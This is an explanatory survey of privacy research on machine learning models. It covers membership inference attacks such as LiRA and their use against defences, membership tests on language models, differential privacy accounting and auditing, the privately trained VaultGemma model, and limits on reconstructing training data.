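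The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. A model is unlikely to label a picture of people "truck" unless it has memorised that picture, so a confident prediction of "truck" is strong evidence that the picture was in the training data.

Training 20,000 models for every new defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues used canaries, records planted in the training data to imitate the most exposed ones. They gave 500 images random wrong labels and trained 64 models, including each canary in half of them. LiRA's results on these canaries came close to its results on the single most exposed image. The 500 most exposed real images would have been a poor substitute, since LiRA identified only 63% of them because exposure falls steeply after the first few.

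### Five defences tested again

Aerni and colleagues then tested five defences that developers might use to reduce leakage without a formal guarantee. One of them, self-supervised learning, was not designed for privacy, and they tested two versions of it. The table shows the share of members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate, first with standard LiRA on random images and then with canaries and an attack chosen to suit each defence.

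| Defence | How it might protect privacy | Accuracy at classifying new images | Random images, standard LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Makes the model less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones in the same order | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps training from pushing the loss too low | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Trains a final model on predictions from models that did not see the image in question | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
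| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns most of what it knows about images without using labels | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Same approach, different training method | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| No defence | – | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

DFKD looked like the best defence in the first test but was second worst in the second. None of the defences protected the canaries well in the second test, but SELENA, which had looked worst in the first, protected them better than RelaxLoss, DFKD or MoCo did.

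For RelaxLoss and DFKD, Aerni and colleagues used LiRA in both tests, so the increases came from the choice of records. DFKD's result is more surprising because its final model never trains on a real image. Developers had sometimes argued that such methods were private because their synthetic images did not look like the originals.

The other defences needed different attacks or canaries. HAMP scrambles the confidence scores that LiRA depends on but leaves the model's chosen label unchanged. Aerni and colleagues therefore tried 18 shifted and flipped copies of each image and recorded which ones the model labelled correctly. This nearly tripled the detection rate on random images.

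SELENA's first stage provably leaks nothing about an image if the adversary queries only that image, but the proof doesn't cover similar images. If a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate in the training data, the wrong label can reach the final model through the duplicate. Aerni and colleagues found that LiRA identified 13.8% of mislabelled canaries without duplicates and 52.7% when duplicates were allowed. The duplicate was present only half the time, which limited the attack. In a further test where it was always present, LiRA identified 99.7%.

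Self-supervised learning largely ignores labels, so mislabelled images made poor canaries. Aerni and colleagues instead used unusual images from another collection, and gave the adversary direct access to the part of the model that learns image features. For MoCo, this access raised the detection rate on random images from 2.0% to 23.6%, and using the unusual images raised it further to 65.0%.

Mislabelled canaries are artificial and may resemble few people's records. But Aerni and colleagues point out that real data contains such errors, and they found mislabelled near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 itself. Their 20,000-model experiment also supports using mislabelled canaries for models without a defence. They had to use judgement to choose canaries for the defended models, so other records might be more exposed.

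### A strong defence with a meaningless guarantee

The best defence in the comparison was DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds random noise. It provides a formal privacy guarantee, which is stronger for smaller values of a number called epsilon. Developers often aim for an epsilon in single digits.

Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored its privacy guarantee. One version classified 91.1% of new images correctly, with an epsilon above 100 million, which is too high for a useful guarantee. LiRA still identified only 9.5% of that model's canaries, compared with 28.5% for the best of the other defences. In another version, with 88.3% accuracy and an epsilon above 3,000, LiRA identified 2.7%. HAMP had the same accuracy as this second version but exposed about ten times as many canaries.

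The original evaluations of the five defences missed this because none compared them with a version of DP-SGD that was more than 80% accurate. Researchers had generally accepted lower accuracy from DP-SGD to keep its formal privacy guarantee, measured by epsilon, at a respectable level, even though the defences they were proposing offered no such guarantee.

DP-SGD's advantage disappeared at higher accuracy. When Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to 91.8%, LiRA identified 63.2% of the canaries, a worse result than SELENA's at 93.1% accuracy. They knew of no attack adapted to DP-SGD that beats LiRA when the adversary sees only the finished model, so DP-SGD's low figures could rise if someone finds one. These results all come from one dataset of small images. They show that a defence can protect ordinary records much better than it guarantees, but they don't establish how well DP-SGD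 would protect hospital records.

### LiRA under more realistic conditions

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that researchers have overstated LiRA's power. The models in earlier tests often fitted their training data far more closely than a careful developer would allow. On CIFAR-10, a typical test model's average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, even though it classified 93.6% of the new images correctly.

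Retraining the model with common techniques against overfitting, such as varying the images during training and randomly switching off parts of the network, reduced the share of members LiRA identified from 10.3% to 2.7% at a 0.1% false positive rate. Starting from a model already trained on a larger image collection reduced it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose to 97.0%, so in this case better privacy on average came with higher accuracy.

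Earlier tests had also helped the attacker by setting the threshold using knowledge of which records were the target model's members, which an outside adversary wouldn't have. Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold using only the reference models and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. On the model with the most protection, the actual rate averaged 0.017%. About 91% of the records flagged as members were members when half the candidates were, 71% when one in ten was, and 49% when one in a hundred was. These averages varied widely between target models.

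LiRA also flagged different records from run to run. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. A developer who ran one audit and removed only the flagged records would therefore miss many that another run would flag. LiRA's overall ranking of images from least to most exposed was more stable.

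These findings seem to conflict with those of Aerni and colleagues, but the two teams were largely answering different questions:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How well does an attack separate members from non-members overall? | Accuracy or AUC |
| How many members can an adversary identify with few false accusations? | True positive rate at a low false positive rate, over the population |
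| How well does the model protect the person it exposes most? | The same rate for canaries, or for one record over many training runs |
| How likely is an accusation to be right? | Precision at a stated base rate |

Techniques against overfitting clearly reduce the number of people an outside adversary can identify, and they make its accusations less reliable. They may protect the most exposed person much less. RelaxLoss, which also limits overfitting, had a detection rate of 2.2% on random images but 74.1% on canaries. A fall in the population rate to 0.5% is therefore weak evidence that everyone is safe.

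LiRA remains a standard benchmark despite these criticisms. Preen and Smith (2026) write in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* that secure research facilities require owners to show that a model won't disclose sensitive information before the model can leave, and that membership inference is one of the standard tests. LiRA usually needs dozens of reference models for each audit, so Preen and Smith looked for statistics of the model's weights that could indicate leakage with less computation. The statistic that tracked LiRA's AUC was different from the one that tracked its true positive rate at a low false positive rate, so a facility would need to decide which kind of leakage concerned it before choosing a statistic.

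### Language models and the problem with dates

Training dozens of reference models is practical for small image classifiers but not for a modern chatbot. Researchers therefore tried attacking language models without using reference models, and some reported an AUC of about 0.8. They often used documents from before the model's training cutoff as members and documents from after it as non-members.

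Testing membership inference by comparing documents from before and after a model's training cutoff has a serious flaw, because old and new documents differ in ways unrelated to training. If an article mentions an election held after the cutoff, anyone can tell that it wasn't in the training data without querying the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which simple classifiers with no access to the model beat the published attacks on several of these tests. When researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, most attacks did little better than guessing.

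The poor results could have meant either that the attacks were weak or that language models leak little about membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested these explanations by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random samples of a large collection of web text. Most experiments used 128 reference models.

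LiRA beat guessing, so the earlier attacks had missed some leakage. But when the models saw each document once and had the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Larger models were not consistently more exposed, perhaps because they also trained on more text. When Hayes and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, the larger ones did leak more.

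Repeating the training data also increased the AUC. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 when trained for one pass through its data, and 0.744 when trained for two passes through half as much. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. At very low false positive rates, however, LiRA sometimes identified fewer members after the later passes, a drop that the AUC alone doesn't show.

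Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with meaningful probability, so a document can be identifiable as training data without being extractable.

### One document or a whole collection

Banaei and colleagues had an even better reference model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and training order for its OLMo 2 models, so they could repeat the final 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and replaced some of the original text with one document chosen at random from each pair. Their reference was the institute's own model, whose training was the same apart from these substitutions. A real adversary would not have such a closely matched reference model.

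Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. The model then trained once on one document from each pair. In 85.4% of pairs, that document's probability rose more than its partner's. The AUC was 0.767, higher than any that Hayes and colleagues found after a single pass. Yet at a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified only 3.8% of members. If half the candidates were members, 79% of the documents it flagged would be members. That share falls to 17% if 5% of candidates are members, and to below 1% if 0.2% are.

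When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each document type, the attack identified 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. The detection rate for papers rose with repeated exposure, from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. The repeated-exposure figures are rough because each test used only about 100 pairs.

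A publisher that wants to know whether a developer trained on its collection can combine weak evidence from many documents, and may not need to identify any single one. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, the test required 14 pairs.

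The comparison documents have to be closely matched, however. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper once. A publisher that compared its papers with unrelated text could therefore find apparently strong evidence that a model had trained on them when it had not, and adding more papers would not correct the error.

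*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that outsiders can't establish the false positive rate of an attack on a commercial model, because they don't know what the training data was or how the developer selected it. Without that rate, they can't show how often the attack would accuse an innocent developer.

Random canaries avoid this problem. For example, a publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, choose one at random to include on its website, and keep the other 999 private. It could then test whether a model gives the published string a higher probability than all the others. A model that wasn't trained on that string would have only a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The publisher knows this false positive rate because it made the random choice, so it needs neither reference models nor any knowledge of the developer's data.

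## Differential privacy accounting

Membership inference tests measure what known attacks can reveal, so a defence may look sound until someone designs a better attack. Differential privacy limits what any attack, known or unknown, can reveal about a single record. The main measure of that limit is epsilon, and privacy accounting means calculating epsilon for a whole training run.

### Why removing names was not enough

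Organisations used to protect the people in their data mainly by deleting names and other identifiers before release. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital records of Massachusetts state employees that still gave each patient's postcode, date of birth and sex. The voter list for the city of Cambridge had the same three details beside each name, and by matching them Sweeney found the medical record of the state's governor. An official who checked only the hospital file could not have seen this risk, which came from combining it with another file. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, credit Sweeney's work with helping to revive computer scientists' interest in protecting privacy in published data.

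In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without it. This strict aim is close to Shannon's perfect secrecy, in which the posterior always equals the prior.

Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that in general a useful database can't meet this aim, because the adversary may have outside information. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The adversary learns little from that alone, but can combine it with the database to work out her height, even if she isn't in the data.

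The proof generalises the example. Someone who knows the data takes a secret about a person and encrypts it with a key derived from the answers the database will give. Only someone who gets those answers can derive the key and read the secret. This fails only if users learn nothing from the database, so Dwork and Naor write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They concede that such an adversary is contrived. Encryption systems avoid the problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas an honest researcher and an adversary see the same database.

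Dwork therefore replaced the absolute aim with a comparison between a release that includes a person's record and one that doesn't. An adversary can learn Terry Gross's height in both cases, so the comparison doesn't count it as a privacy loss. In effect, Dwork changed the baseline from an adversary who knows nothing about the data to one who knows everything that the other records reveal.

### What the definition promises

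A randomised procedure M, such as a training algorithm, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the following holds for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The output may be a table of statistics or all the weights of a trained model. As with epsilon, a smaller delta means stronger protection.

In a survey about drug use, for example, each person might give their true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer with probability 25%. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a user as from a non-user, so e^ε is 3, epsilon is about 1.1 and delta is zero. A researcher learns little about a person from their answer. But if a share p of people use drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5p, so the researcher can estimate p well from thousands of answers.

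Delta allows for rare failures. A procedure that published one record chosen at random from n would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1/n, so delta should be far smaller than 1/n. The inequality must hold for every record, not just on average, so the "name and shame" defence, which always reveals whether one particular person's record is in the data, fails the definition at any epsilon unless delta is 1.

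If delta is zero, an adversary's posterior belief that a record was in the data can be at most e^ε times the prior. They can therefore gain at most ε / ln 2 bits, or about 1.44 bits per unit of epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, an adversary who starts at 50% can reach at most 73%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the real prior, since the limit on the gain applies to every prior.

The definition also limits membership inference directly. As *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) explains, any test that tries to tell whether a record was in the data must satisfy

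true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Take a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible delta. At an epsilon of 1, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. At an epsilon of 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the right-hand side exceeds 100%, so this inequality imposes no limit. A second inequality, which Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, also state, is

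true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate − δ)

It sets a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly any protection.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

A developer could add noise to a finished model, but usually nobody knows a tight limit on how much one record can change its weights. The noise would have to cover the worst case and would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, instead limit each record's influence at every step of training. Their method, DP-SGD, works as follows:

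1. The algorithm picks a random sample of the training data, including each record with a small probability q.
2. For each record in the sample, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how changes to the model's weights would affect the loss on that record.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, it shrinks a gradient of length 5 to a fifth of its size and leaves one of length 0.5 alone.
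4. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ × C, and divides by the expected sample size.
5. It adjusts the weights using this noisy average and repeats the process for T steps.

A picture of people mislabelled as "truck" would normally produce a large gradient. Clipping limits its effect on each step, and the noise helps hide the effect that remains. Sampling also helps, because most steps don't use the picture and the adversary doesn't know which do. Abadi and colleagues assume a strong adversary, who knows the training method, can inspect the model's weights and may control every other record.

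Epsilon depends on q, σ and T, and the calculation is valid only if the code samples records as the proof assumes. Abadi and colleagues assumed that each record enters a sample independently. They note that developers usually shuffle the data and split it into groups instead, because that is more efficient. The epsilon those developers report may therefore be for a slightly different algorithm from the one they ran.

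### Adding up the privacy loss

For a particular output o, the privacy loss is

log( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] )

The privacy loss is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, much like the one LiRA estimates. It is random because of the noise. Accountants are methods for adding up the loss over many steps, and they differ in how much information about its distribution they use.

Basic composition adds the epsilons of all the steps, and then the deltas. It allows for the possibility that every step leaks as much as it can, always in the same direction. In reality the noise makes a record look present in some steps and absent in others, so the losses partly cancel. Advanced composition takes this into account. For T steps with an epsilon of ε₀ each, it gives

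ε = ε₀ × √(2T × ln(1/δ′)) + T × ε₀ × (e^ε₀ − 1)

where δ′ is an extra amount added to the total delta. When ε₀ is very small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant also uses the exact shape of the noise. For each of many values of λ, it computes α(λ), the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × loss), at each step. These values add up across steps, and the accountant converts the total into a guarantee:

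δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε)

Rényi accountants are a later form of the same idea. Numerical accountants track the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss and calculate the smallest delta for each epsilon. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) treat these accountants' results for DP-SGD as exact apart from rounding.

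The differences are easiest to see in a simplified training run. Suppose that it has 10,000 steps, that each step uses the whole dataset, and that the noise is 100 times as large as the largest contribution a record can make. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) shows that the loss from one such step follows a bell curve with mean ρ = 1/(2 × 100²) and variance 2ρ. Over 10,000 steps, the total has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. The moments formula then becomes

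δ = exp(−(ε − 0.5)² / 2)

For a delta of 0.00001, this gives an epsilon of about 5.3. The other methods give very different answers for the same run:

| Accounting method | Epsilon at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | about 490 |
| Advanced composition | about 50 |
| Moments accountant | 5.3 |
| Exact calculation | 4.4 |

Abadi and colleagues found a similar gap for a run that sampled 1% of the data at each of 10,000 steps. Advanced composition gave an epsilon of 9.34, and the moments accountant gave 1.26.

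### The same leakage under different epsilons

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) compared privacy accounting methods on simple models trained on shopping records and attacked the same models. Accuracy in the table is relative to ordinary training, and the attack had a false positive rate of 5%.

| Relative accuracy | Members the attack identified | Basic | Advanced | Rényi |
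|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5.6% | 125 | 12.3 | 1 |
| 71% | 7.8% | 8,421 | 37,722 | 10 |
| 92% | 8.9% | 44,770 | 350 million | 100 |

The models in each row were trained with the same level of noise, so the choice of accountant had no effect on what they leaked. Advanced composition did worse than basic composition in the last two rows because its formula contains e^ε₀, which grows very quickly once the per-step epsilon is large.

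Erlingsson and colleagues were responding to a 2019 study by Jayaraman and Evans that seemed to show newer accounting methods making privacy worse. Jayaraman and Evans trained models to the same target epsilon under different accounting methods and attacked them. At an epsilon of 100, the attack consistently identified 152 members under basic composition and 456 under Rényi accounting. It identified more under Rényi accounting because tighter accounting lets a developer reach the same epsilon with less noise. When Erlingsson and colleagues rearranged the results to compare models with about the same training loss, the attack found 152 members in the model with an epsilon of 100 under basic composition, and 122 in the model with an epsilon of 1 under Rényi accounting.

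A developer who adopts a tighter privacy accountant can keep the noise the same and report a smaller epsilon, which doesn't change the leakage. The developer can also reduce the noise and report the same epsilon as before, which increases the leakage.

*Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) describes a new Rényi accountant that gives smaller epsilons than accountants known as "lossless" in most of the settings tested. The exceptions were runs with few steps or σ = 1. A published epsilon is thus an upper bound that someone may later lower without retraining the model.

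### Auditing

An accountant proves that epsilon is no higher than some value. An auditor uses an attack to show that it is no lower than some other value. Rearranging the limit on membership tests gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If an attack identifies 20% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, epsilon must be at least ln(200), or about 5.3. If the developer had claimed an epsilon of 2, the proof or the code would contain an error. This lower bound can be very loose. The tuned DP-SGD model that beat five other defences had an epsilon above 100 million, but LiRA's detection rate of 9.5% on canaries shows only that epsilon was at least about 4.6.

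Auditors need many trials to establish a high lower bound. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack is right every time. Even with no false positives, the attack's actual false positive rate could plausibly be 0.3%, so the auditor can conclude only that epsilon is at least about 5.8. Few developers could train a large language model even twice for an audit. One-run audits, which *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) aims to improve, avoid repeated training. The auditor prepares many canaries, includes a random half of them in a single training run, and checks how well an attack can tell which ones the model trained on.

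For the three noise levels in the table above, Erlingsson and colleagues used the difference between the true and false positive rates to calculate lower bounds of 0.006, 0.04 and 0.05, against upper bounds of 1, 10 and 100. Applying the ratio formula to the same attack results gives about 0.11, 0.44 and 0.58 before allowing for sampling error, but these values are still far below the upper bounds.

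Part of the gap between an audit's lower bound and the accountant's upper bound may come from weak attacks or loose accounting. But Gomez and colleagues cite audits in which the adversary could choose the whole training set, however unnatural, and the lower bounds came close to the numerical accountants' upper bounds. Modern accounting of DP-SGD therefore seems nearly tight in the worst case. A low audit result on ordinary data mostly reflects the easier conditions of the test, and an adversary with unusual data or a better attack could do more damage than the audit measured.

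### What to report besides epsilon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, in March 2025. When NIST announced the guidelines, it gave the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy can't support that promise, because it only limits how much one record changes the chance of identification, and someone with outside knowledge may still identify the person.

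A meaningful claim must also state the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one record. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports that this was among nine kinds of information experts wanted to see in a report, along with the mechanism, the deployment model and the results of empirical tests. The unit matters because protection weakens quickly when a person contributes several records. Dwork and Naor show that the factor e^ε becomes e^(cε) for a group of c records. If a developer protects each message with an epsilon of 1, someone who wrote 20 messages has a combined epsilon of up to 20, so the factor can reach e^20, or about 485 million.

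Even with a clear unit, a single pair of epsilon and delta can greatly understate the protection. The pair describes the worst procedure that could satisfy it, and DP-SGD usually protects much better than that. Gomez and colleagues examined a published training run with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001. Based on this pair alone, an attack with a false positive rate of 10% might identify more than 99.9% of members. The full calculation shows that no attack with that false positive rate could identify more than 61%.

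They recommend reporting a different number, μ, from a variant called Gaussian differential privacy. A guarantee of μ means that deciding whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as deciding which of two bell curves produced a single number, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. The highest possible true positive rate is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ)

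where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table uses Gomez and colleagues' conversions for Gaussian noise, with a delta of 0.00001, and shows the most members any attack could identify at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Epsilon | Limit from epsilon and delta alone | μ | Limit from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.50 | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.92 | 1.5% |
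| 6 | 40% | 1.31 | 3.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 7.8% |

The same curve also limits other attacks, such as reconstruction, relative to how often they would succeed without the model. An epsilon of 8 may therefore offer real protection, but a reader can't work out μ from a published epsilon and delta without knowing what kind of procedure produced them. Epsilons calculated at different deltas aren't comparable. Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of one in a billion is slightly more private than Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of one in 100,000.

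The Census Bureau reported an epsilon of 19.61 for the 2020 US Census data used to draw voting districts, and critics questioned whether such a high figure protected anyone. Terada and colleagues returned to the original noise settings and found that, at a 1% false positive rate, they limit an attacker as much as an epsilon of about 4.25 with a delta of zero. This caps the attacker's detection rate near 70%, whereas the published epsilon and delta allow nearly 100%. A 70% cap is still weak, although it applies to a worst-case adversary. Terada and colleagues also show that converting guarantees into single epsilon-delta pairs can reverse the order of two methods, so that the one that limits attackers more at a given false positive rate appears less private.

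### A language model with a guarantee

*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters trained entirely under differential privacy. Google released the weights publicly, and the team described it as the largest open model trained this way from the start. Many earlier projects used DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller dataset, which does not protect people whose data the model had already memorised.

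The guarantee is an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most about one in nine billion, calculated with a numerical accountant. Training took 100,000 steps, each with about 518,000 text sequences on average. The noise was only about 0.6 times the largest contribution that one sequence could make. Large samples make this workable because the useful signal grows with the number of sequences while the noise in each step stays the same size.

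The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). For any one sequence, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most about 0.74%, which is a strong guarantee for a passage that occurs once. But the team sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. The simplest bound for seven copies is an epsilon of 14, which gives almost no protection at the same false positive rate. The guarantee is also weaker for long documents, which are split over several sequences, and much weaker for a person whose details appear in many documents across the web.

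To test for memorisation, the team gave several Gemma models the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether they produced the next 50. Every model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages at least approximately, but the team detected none from VaultGemma, which was trained with it.

Private training made the model less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, answered 39.8% correctly, and GPT-2, from 2019, answered 6.0%. The team judged private training to be roughly five years behind ordinary training.

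### Protecting a record and withholding a fact

Suppose a thousand training documents explain how to make a poison. Removing any one of them would barely change what the model learns, so the model could satisfy the definition with a very small epsilon and still explain the process to anyone who asked. Even if epsilon is 0.1 for each document, the factor for all thousand is e^100, which is too large to be a useful limit. Dwork and Naor intended protection to weaken as groups grow, because they wanted researchers to be able to learn facts about large groups.

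Differential privacy allows a model to learn common facts but doesn't ensure that it will. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated some more often than others. With an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The noise prevented the model from learning them, even though the guarantee for a single record offers no meaningful protection to a fact repeated that often. The experiment was small, with five facts at each level of repetition.

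VaultGemma learned more, despite its lower epsilon. Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. On AI topics, most of them too recent for GPT-2 XL to have seen, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 27.7% for GPT-2 XL and 51.9% for Gemma 3. On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL. Other improvements in language models since 2019 may explain part of its lead on AI topics, and the automatic checker often disagreed with human judges. Still, two models with single-digit or low double-digit epsilons differed greatly in which repeated facts they learned. Epsilon doesn't show whether a model can give a dangerous answer, so an evaluator has to question the model to find out.

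Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a dangerous detail that appears in only one document. But a developer who knew which document that was could leave it out of the training data instead of adding noise to everything else.

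## Reconstruction, extraction and unlearning

An adversary may already know that a person's record was in the training data and want to know what it contained. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gives the example of photos that people share privately on a social network. Anyone can see who has an account, so membership is not secret, but a model trained on the photos could reveal them.

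Reconstruction means recovering all or part of a hidden record's content. It usually takes much more information than membership inference, so a guarantee that gives almost no protection against membership inference can still give strong protection against reconstruction.

### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues study an adversary who knows the training method, the finished model's weights and every training record except one. This adversary can train many models, each with a different stand-in for the missing record, and then train another network to work out the record from a model's weights. The attack recovered close copies of training images from small image classifiers. Training a classifier with differential privacy stopped the attack, even at large epsilons that barely reduced accuracy.

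A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, so they also defined a guarantee called reconstruction robustness. To use it, an evaluator needs a prior over what the missing record Z might be, a measure of the error in a guess, and the largest error η that still counts as success. For a photo of a car, success might mean getting the number plate right, whatever the background looks like. A training method M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every attack R and every set of other records D₋,

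Pr[error(Z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ

In other words, no attack succeeds with a probability above γ. Some of that probability has nothing to do with the model, because the adversary could simply guess. The baseline κ is the success rate of the best guess without the model. If M satisfies differential privacy with a delta of zero, γ is at most κ × e^ε. For N equally likely candidates, where only an exact match counts, Balle and colleagues quote a slightly tighter limit from research on information flow:

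γ ≤ e^ε / (N + e^ε − 1)

The table shows this limit for two values of epsilon.

| Equally likely candidates | Chance of guessing without the model | Highest chance at ε = 1 | Highest chance at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.027% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00027% | 0.3% |

When the adversary only has to decide which of two records was in the data, the task is essentially membership inference, and an epsilon of 8 guarantees almost no protection. With a million candidates, the same epsilon limits the chance of exact recovery to about 0.3%. The model can still improve the adversary's chances nearly 3,000-fold, a gain of about 11.5 bits, but singling out one candidate in a million takes about 20 bits.

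An epsilon of 8 could therefore be far too weak for a hospital whose patients would suffer if anyone learned they were in the data, but fairly strong for a company that wants to protect the random six-digit code in each customer's record. But the 0.3% limit applies to each record, so across a million customers it would allow about 3,000 correct reconstructions on average.

The protection also depends on the adversary's prior. If the adversary has already narrowed the million codes down to ten, the limit rises from 0.3% to 99.7%. Balle and colleagues suggest that developers agree on a realistic κ with experts in the field. They think the estimate may not need to be very cautious, because the guarantee already assumes that the adversary knows every other record.

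A refusal test couldn't have measured any of this, because the models in these experiments label images and the adversary studies their weights without making a request that a model could refuse.

### Tighter limits for DP-SGD

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, so its delta is above zero and the simple limit of κ × e^ε doesn't apply. Balle and colleagues derived a version for Rényi accounting, but it is often loose. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) instead calculates the limit directly from the noise level, the number of training steps and the sampling rate.

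Their limit equals the highest true positive rate that a membership test could have at a false positive rate of κ. If each of T steps uses the whole dataset, and the noise is σ times the largest contribution a record can make, it is

γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. Take a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 100, which has an epsilon of about 4.4 at a delta of 0.00001. For an adversary choosing among ten equally likely candidates, the new limit is 39%, compared with 52% under the earlier Rényi version.

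The new limit seems close to the best possible. In tests on CIFAR-10 images with ten candidates, the earlier limit ruled nothing out at an epsilon of 10, while an attack that the three researchers designed came very close to the new one. Their attack had access to the noisy gradients from every training step, which outsiders rarely see, so a real adversary would probably do worse.

They also found that epsilon alone doesn't determine the risk of reconstruction. They compared training runs that all had 100 steps, an epsilon of 4 and a delta of 0.00001, again with ten candidates. When each record had a 1% chance of entering each step, the limit on reconstruction was about 20% and their attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When the chance was 99%, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time.

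A developer worried mainly about reconstruction could therefore choose the amount of noise based on that risk rather than on epsilon. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) describes a way to do this. The developer chooses a target level of protection, then works out how much noise it requires, using sample data to estimate how uncertain an adversary would be.

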